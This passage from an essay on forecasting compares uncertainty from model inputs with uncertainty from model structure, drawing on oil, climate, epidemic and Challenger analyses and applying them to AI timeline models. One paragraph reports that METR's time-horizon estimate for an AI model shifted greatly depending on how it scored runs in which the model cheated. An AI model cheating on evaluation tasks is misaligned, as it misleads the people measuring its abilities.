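where $\delta$, the discrepancy, is the error that remains even when every input is correct. The forecaster gives $\delta$ its own probability distribution and samples it along with the inputs. Oakley notes that this can account fully for structural uncertainty even with only one model, whereas averaging treats one of the listed models as true. However, specifying $\delta$ usefully requires suitable data.

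In *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) tried the method without such data. Their model used 24 uncertain inputs to estimate the net benefit per person of having British doctors prescribe exercise. The average was £247, with a 95% interval from −£315 to £1,002.

Nobody had measured the programme's costs and health effects over people's lifetimes, so the analysts couldn't estimate the model's overall error. They divided the model into its component equations and asked whether each would necessarily give a correct result from correct inputs. For example, the model added up the costs of heart disease, stroke and diabetes for patients who had more than one of them, but treating two diseases together may cost more or less than treating them separately. Wherever the analysts saw a possible error, they added a term with a mean of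 zero and usually a standard deviation of 5% of the affected quantity.

They ended up with 48 error terms. The average benefit stayed at £247, but the interval widened to between −£886 and £1,444, and the probability that the programme was worthwhile fell from 77% to 66%. Errors in the equations now contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the inputs. The 5% figure was their own judgement, so they also tried halving and doubling it for different groups of terms. In all 81 combinations, the most important errors were in the equations that predicted how many people would develop each disease.

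They then improved that part of the model by letting people gradually give up exercise, and the average benefit fell to £71. The error terms had shown where the model was weak, but they couldn't have produced this shift because each had an average of zero. Modelers would choose a non-zero average only if they already thought the model was wrong in a particular direction, and then they could try to correct it. Strong and colleagues therefore considered the method most useful for finding the parts of a model that need more work.

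They also observed that adding detail to a model turns uncertainty about structure into uncertainty about parameters. The improved model no longer needed an error term for the assumption that exercise habits stay constant, but it did need a distribution for how many people continue each year. This supports Pratt's view of where to draw the line. It also gives a practical reason to turn a structural assumption into a parameter, because data on how many people keep exercising are much easier to find than data on the size of a model's error.

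### Errors that experiments can reveal

Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, separate the errors that modelers can investigate with the model they have from those they can't. Internal discrepancy comes from simplifications that modelers can change between runs, such as a fixed input, a coarse grouping or a rule without random variation. External discrepancy comes from processes outside the model, including ones that nobody has thought of.

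Kwa's model uses one path for the future growth of compute, but anyone could rerun the simulation with many other paths and measure how much the predicted date varies. By contrast, neither his model nor the AI Futures Model includes AI's effect on the wider economy or how that could feed back into AI progress. No experiment on the existing code can measure the error from that omission.

Goldstein and colleagues say that adding the same percentage of error to every output is much better than ignoring discrepancy. But they recommend more care, because a simplification may be harmless for some inputs and serious for others. In Kwa's model, for example, the assumption about substitution between tasks hardly matters while automation is low, so an error term for it should start small and grow as automation approaches 100%.

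An error term, like a switch, can represent either a lasting fact or something that changes during the run. If the growth equation is typically off by 30% in a given year, its six-year average will typically be off by 12% if the yearly errors are independent, but by 30% if the error comes from a permanent bottleneck.

### Setting the error without outcomes

When researchers can measure a quantity repeatedly, they can estimate the size of an error term from experience. Draper gives the example of the speed of light. About every 20 years, physicists accepted a new value that lay outside the range they had previously thought possible. The random variation within each experiment understated the total error because each experiment also had its own bias. Comparing experiments shows how large those biases tend to be, so analysts can add a term for them and get more realistic ranges.

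The arrival of an AI milestone offers no such history. In the fast model, $T = G/g$, a forecaster might multiply the waiting time by an error factor that is as likely to lengthen it as to shorten it. The result depends heavily on how large she thinks the error could be:

| Error factor, 80% interval | 80% interval for arrival in years | Chance of more than 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 2.7 to 13.4 | 0.01% |
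| Up to 1.5 either way | 2.4 to 14.8 | 0.05% |
| Up to 2 either way | 2.1 to 17.3 | 0.3% |
| Up to 3 either way | 1.5 to 23.4 | 1.5% |

A forecaster could defend any of these rows, but the chance of a very late date varies across them by a factor of more than 100. David Cox, another discussant of Draper's paper, worried that assigning probabilities to models could introduce "an air of bogus quantification". He had led a report on future AIDS cases in Britain that showed the results of 11 models and discussed their strengths and limitations in words. Draper answered that decision-makers given only rival curves have to combine them by intuition, and may do it worse than a statistician would. Publishing the whole table and stating a preference for one row partly addresses both concerns.

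Intermediate quantities such as benchmark scores can help set the error terms for individual equations if the record is long enough. Kwa wanted to test his model against the years before 2026 but doubted this was feasible. His model mainly describes the effect of automation, and AI had automated very little research before 2025.

Even a long record may come from the wrong conditions. Engineers had data on the space shuttle's rubber seals from 23 flights at temperatures between 53 and 81°F before *Challenger* launched at 31°F and exploded in 1986. Michael Lavine pointed out that with enough further flights above 53°F, averaging over a fixed list of equations would have made analysts almost certain about the risk at 31°F without any observations near that temperature. Similarly, many years of data at 40% automation could make a forecaster unjustifiably confident about 99% automation. Aart de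 Vos recommended models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. An error term can also grow this way, but the forecaster still has to decide how fast.

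## Which kind of spread was larger where both were measured

There is little data on how wrong an AI timeline model can be, but researchers in other fields have varied both inputs and models in the same study. The inputs produced more spread in some studies and the models did in others, and much of the difference comes from how each study was designed.

### An oil forecast with both kinds

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran 10 econometric models under 12 scenarios, each with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Changing the scenario changes a model's inputs, so the spread across scenarios for one model is the nearest equivalent here to within-model spread.

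The group's report focused on a single "reference" scenario, under which the ten models predicted an average price of \$39 a barrel for 1986. Treating the models as equally likely gives a 90% range of \$27 to \$51. The actual price was about \$13.

Draper reanalysed the forecast using all 12 scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual conditions it required. The group hadn't estimated how far a model might miss even under the right scenario, so he assumed a standard deviation of 25% of each prediction. He then simulated 100,000 prices and split their variance:

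| Source of spread | Variance | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Models, given the scenario | 363 | 40% |
| Prediction error, given both | 178 | 20% |

Inputs and models therefore contributed almost equally. The actual price of \$13 was still below the 1st percentile of this much wider distribution, which was \$14, and well below its 90% range of \$20 to \$92. But such a price was now unlikely rather than out of the question. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested \$500 billion based on forecasts like the original one. He argues that they would have hedged much more if they had seen the wider distribution, which needed no information from after 1980.

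The equal split between scenarios and models depends heavily on two scenarios that assumed a sudden drop in production capacity in OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. In one of them, the models' average price was \$121, with a standard deviation of \$67 across models, compared with a standard deviation of \$8 in the reference scenario. The two scenarios had a combined probability of 8%, but Draper's figures imply that they supplied about two thirds of the total variance. If they are removed and the other probabilities are scaled up to compensate, the models contribute nearly twice as much variance as the scenarios.

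The two kinds of spread are also harder to separate in these two scenarios. The models agreed fairly well under ordinary conditions but responded very differently to a shock. The calculation counts that disagreement as model uncertainty, even though it appears only when an input is extreme.

Draper's analysis of the *Challenger* launch shows a similar pattern. He compared six equations for the probability that cold would damage a joint's rubber seal. Five of them fitted the 23 earlier flights well and gave almost the same estimates at the temperatures of those flights. At 31°F, far below that range, their average estimates ran from 54% to 97%.

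Differences between the equations accounted for about 30% of the variance at 31°F, and uncertainty within them for the other 70%. However, an equation with a squared temperature term that had a weight of only 6% contributed about 43% of the total variance, mostly because the data left its own prediction at 31°F so uncertain. An analyst who used only the standard logistic equation would have found less than half the total variance. Slightly more than half of the missing variance came from differences between the equations, and the rest from greater uncertainty within some of the equations left out.

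### When inputs spread further than models

In climate science, one model with varied parameters has produced a wider range than a collection of separate models. In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) ran thousands of simulations on volunteers' personal computers. They varied six parameters that govern clouds and rain, giving each two or three values that experts considered plausible. Each simulation included 15 years with doubled carbon dioxide, which they used to estimate the eventual warming.

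Climate sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5°C across roughly 400 versions of the model. That was more than twice the range among the separately built models in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Most versions were near the standard version's 3.4°C, and 4.2% exceeded 8°C.

The very high values depended on one parameter, which controls how readily rising air mixes with the air around it. When Stainforth and colleagues left out the versions that changed this parameter, no version exceeded 8°C. Leaving out changes to another parameter, the threshold at which cloud water turns to rain, slightly raised the share above 8°C, to 4.9%. A team that varied only the other five parameters could therefore have reported a much narrower range.

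The 4.2% is a share of model versions, not a probability. The team called its choice of parameter values relatively arbitrary and declined to give a probability distribution. It also couldn't rule out the extreme versions by comparing them with the present climate, because those versions matched observations about as well as other leading models did. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C, which makes values such as 8 or 11°C look improbable. A wide range produced by plausible-looking parameters can therefore include many values that later evidence counts against.

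The experiment also tested the common shortcut of changing one parameter at a time and adding up the effects on the strength of the climate's feedbacks, instead of running every combination. The shortcut systematically underestimated climate sensitivity, and more than 20% of its predictions were off by over two standard errors. Joint sampling is therefore still needed to measure within-model spread, though changing inputs one at a time, as Kwa did to find out which of his mattered, is a reasonable way to rank them.

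Two earlier studies had sampled uncertain inputs in simpler climate models, as Lucarini (2002), in *Towards a definition of climate science*, describes. Both forecast the warming between 1990 and about 2100:

| Study | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wigley and Raper | 3.1°C | 1.7 to 4.9°C |
| Webster and colleagues | 2.3°C | 1.1 to 4.5°C |

The medians differ by 0.8°C, while each interval is more than 3°C wide. In an equal mixture of two bell curves with these medians and widths, the difference between the medians would make up about one seventh of the variance. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and part of the difference comes from how each study treated future emissions.

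The IPCC's range for the same period, 1.4 to 5.8°C, was wider than either interval and drew on several larger models. It had no probability attached, so we can't tell whether it reflected more uncertainty or was just more inclusive. Lucarini argued that it wasn't an analysis of structural uncertainty, because no robust statistical method connected it to the models' results.

Climate economists have made a more controlled comparison. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) ran six combined models of the economy and the climate, using the same distributions of population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity in each.

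Some of the models were too slow to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model on a small grid of input values. The researchers fitted a formula to each model's results, then drew inputs at random and used the formulas instead of the models. They concluded that, for outcomes up to 2100 such as temperature and economic damage, the three inputs contributed more uncertainty than the differences among the six model structures. In most cases, productivity growth had much more influence than the other two inputs.

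Compounding probably explains much of this. In any of the models, one extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 2.4 times as large after 90 years as it would otherwise be. Similarly, in the fast timeline model $T = G/g$, about three quarters of the variance on a log scale comes from the yearly gain $g$.

The design also favoured this result. Modelers who disagree about the economy may also disagree about future productivity, and giving them all the same distribution removes that part of their disagreement. The six models came from teams that accepted an invitation and managed to incorporate the inputs, so they represent only some of the structures that economists could defend. Gillingham and colleagues listed seven kinds of uncertainty, including coding errors and mistaken theory, and said they had studied parameters thoroughly but model structure only to a limited extent.

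They contrast their work with a US government estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. That estimate used three models and standardized one uncertain input, climate sensitivity, but the resulting distributions still varied substantially from model to model. The number of inputs researchers sample can therefore affect which kind of spread looks larger, because each influential input they add usually increases the within-model spread while the models stay the same.

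### When models spread further than inputs

Epidemic modelers have more often found the opposite. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the variation between models was similar to or greater than the variation within any one of them. A single model tended to capture less than half of the combined uncertainty, measured by the width of the middle 50% of outcomes.

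In this study, the teams chose their own assumptions about the disease, people's behaviour and the effect of interventions. The "between-model" spread therefore includes differences in parameter values as well as equations, whereas Gillingham and colleagues removed differences in three major inputs. Both findings can be correct because the two studies measured slightly different things.

Epidemic forecasts can also be scored against what happened. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined 14 rounds of projections made between February 2021 and November 2022 in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. The hub combined the teams' projections in a mixture, leaving out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value.

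A sound 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The actual rates were:

| Outcome | Median single model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

If a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a rate of about 41% means that the errors were typically 3.6 times as large as the model's stated spread implied. For the mixture, the figure is about 1.6. Preserving the disagreement between models corrected much, but not all, of their overconfidence.

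The mixture also scored better than a form of percentile averaging that took the median across the models at each percentile. This supports using a mixture when models represent rival accounts, though not necessarily an untrimmed one, because Howerton and colleagues found that the trimmed mixture scored better than the untrimmed one.

They scored the projections only for weeks in which a scenario's assumptions had stayed reasonably close to reality, which left 31% of the total. Unexpected virus variants made the assumptions out of date after 22 weeks on average. The coverage rates therefore describe how the models did when the outside inputs were roughly right. The oil forecasters' reference scenario didn't meet that condition.

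Even under that condition, all the models could be wrong together. The scenarios for the Delta variant included a realistic range for how easily it spread, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. No mixture of the submitted projections could have fully corrected the errors the models shared.

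A later round came close to isolating the effect of the equations. Its scenarios fixed how long immunity lasted on average and the lowest level to which it would fall, but not the exact path of the decline. Some models' projections depended heavily on this structural choice.

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections* reports that combined projections for England also fitted the data better than the individual models did during the Omicron waves of late 2021 and 2022. The combined projections performed worst around the peaks and troughs of the epidemic.

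The same disagreement about model structure can greatly affect one forecast and barely affect another. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, using simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. In one case, two models assumed that immunity was permanent and two assumed that it lasted 26 weeks on average. Each model also had its own average transmission rate.

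With permanent immunity, an outbreak can't cause more than 1,000 infections. If immunity fades, the disease may persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 infections in a year. Percentile averaging produced a forecast that peaked between these ranges, at 1,000 to 1,500 infections. The mixture scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes.

The dispute about immunity made almost no difference to the number of infections in the worst week, because the first wave was the largest and came before immunity had time to fade. Differences in the transmission rate mattered most, and percentile averaging scored better in 54% of outcomes. That share rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, as percentile averaging assumes. All these outcomes came from the same family of equations as the forecasts, so neither method was tested on outcomes from outside that family.

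AI milestones can differ in the same way. Disagreement about how research speeds up after AI has taken over all coding can't affect the forecast date of the Automated Coder, but it could account for most of the uncertainty about when superintelligence arrives.

### The spread of AI forecasts

No AI study has compared the two kinds of spread as systematically as these, and only partial measurements exist. One of them concerns an input to the forecasts. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR changed how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours.

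The interval spans three doublings of the time horizon, while the change in scoring moved the estimate by at least 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers 12 months of progress and the scoring change at least 18. METR did not regard its figures as robust. Still, a forecaster who sampled the starting horizon only from the published interval would leave out the larger source of uncertainty. She could include it by adding a switch between scoring methods, but its setting depends on what she wants a time horizon to measure, which more test runs wouldn't settle.

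A forum analysis of AI risk measured the effect of changing a model's structure. It started from a 2021 model by Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions that must all hold for an AI catastrophe to occur. The revised model added timing, so that out-of-control AI could cause the catastrophe only if it did so before researchers solved AI alignment or another disaster struck.

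This lowered the estimated risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The change wasn't purely structural, because the new structure needed estimates of when each event might happen, which the old one didn't use. The analysis also didn't compare the shift with the spread from uncertain probabilities, and a shift in a risk estimate can't be converted directly into years.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland published three arrival-date forecasts, one each. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each forecaster's waiting time $T$ is lognormal, with a spread that matches the 10th and 90th percentiles, and that the three are weighted equally. Differences between their medians then account for less than a tenth of the variance of $\ln T$.

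That figure is a poor measure of structural uncertainty, because all three forecasters used the same simulation, and their intervals already include adjustments for its possible flaws. The five models that Epoch AI compared in 2023 had much less in common, and their medians ranged from 2052 to after 3000.

Past revisions don't show that one kind of uncertainty is larger either. Davidson's median shifted because of new inputs, but when the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, most of the shift came from new equations.

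### What made each kind larger

Uncertain inputs caused the larger spread where a few of them compounded over many decades or interacted strongly, and where all the models used the same input distributions. Differences between models mattered more where teams chose their own assumptions, or where the outcome depended on the disputed mechanism. Both kinds of spread can grow when a model is applied far from its data. At 31°F, for example, the *Challenger* equations diverged and one of them also became very uncertain.

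AI timelines combine these conditions. Effective compute grows by compounding, so its growth rate is an influential input. The forecasts also extend to levels of automation that nobody has observed, where equations that fit today's data can diverge. A forecaster therefore can't use a ratio from oil or epidemics to decide how much to widen her own distribution. She can calculate the two terms for the models she has if she samples the influential inputs within each one and reports which inputs she forced the models to share. The result will describe only those models, and only outcomes could show whether she included a broad enough range of them.

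The COVID-19 hub could check its intervals against many weeks of results from many places. The Automated Coder will arrive at most once, and a single date is very little evidence about calibration. Suppose one forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, while an overconfident rival's do so only 40% of the time. If the milestone arrives inside both intervals, that favours the first forecaster by only two to one. With 15 independent outcomes, a test that requires at least 10 to fall inside the intervals would correctly pass the first forecaster 94% of the time and correctly fail the overconfident one 97% of the time.

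Several AI milestones wouldn't provide 15 independent tests, because unexpectedly fast progress would tend to bring them all forward together. Forecasters may also disagree about whether a milestone has arrived, since few companies will have to choose between firing their engineers and giving up AI. The late tail takes longest to check, because Lifland's 90th percentile is October 2070, more than four decades away.

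The August forecasts also assume that no government slows development. If one does, the eventual arrival date won't test them, just as the hub's researchers couldn't fairly judge a projection after a new variant had invalidated its assumptions.
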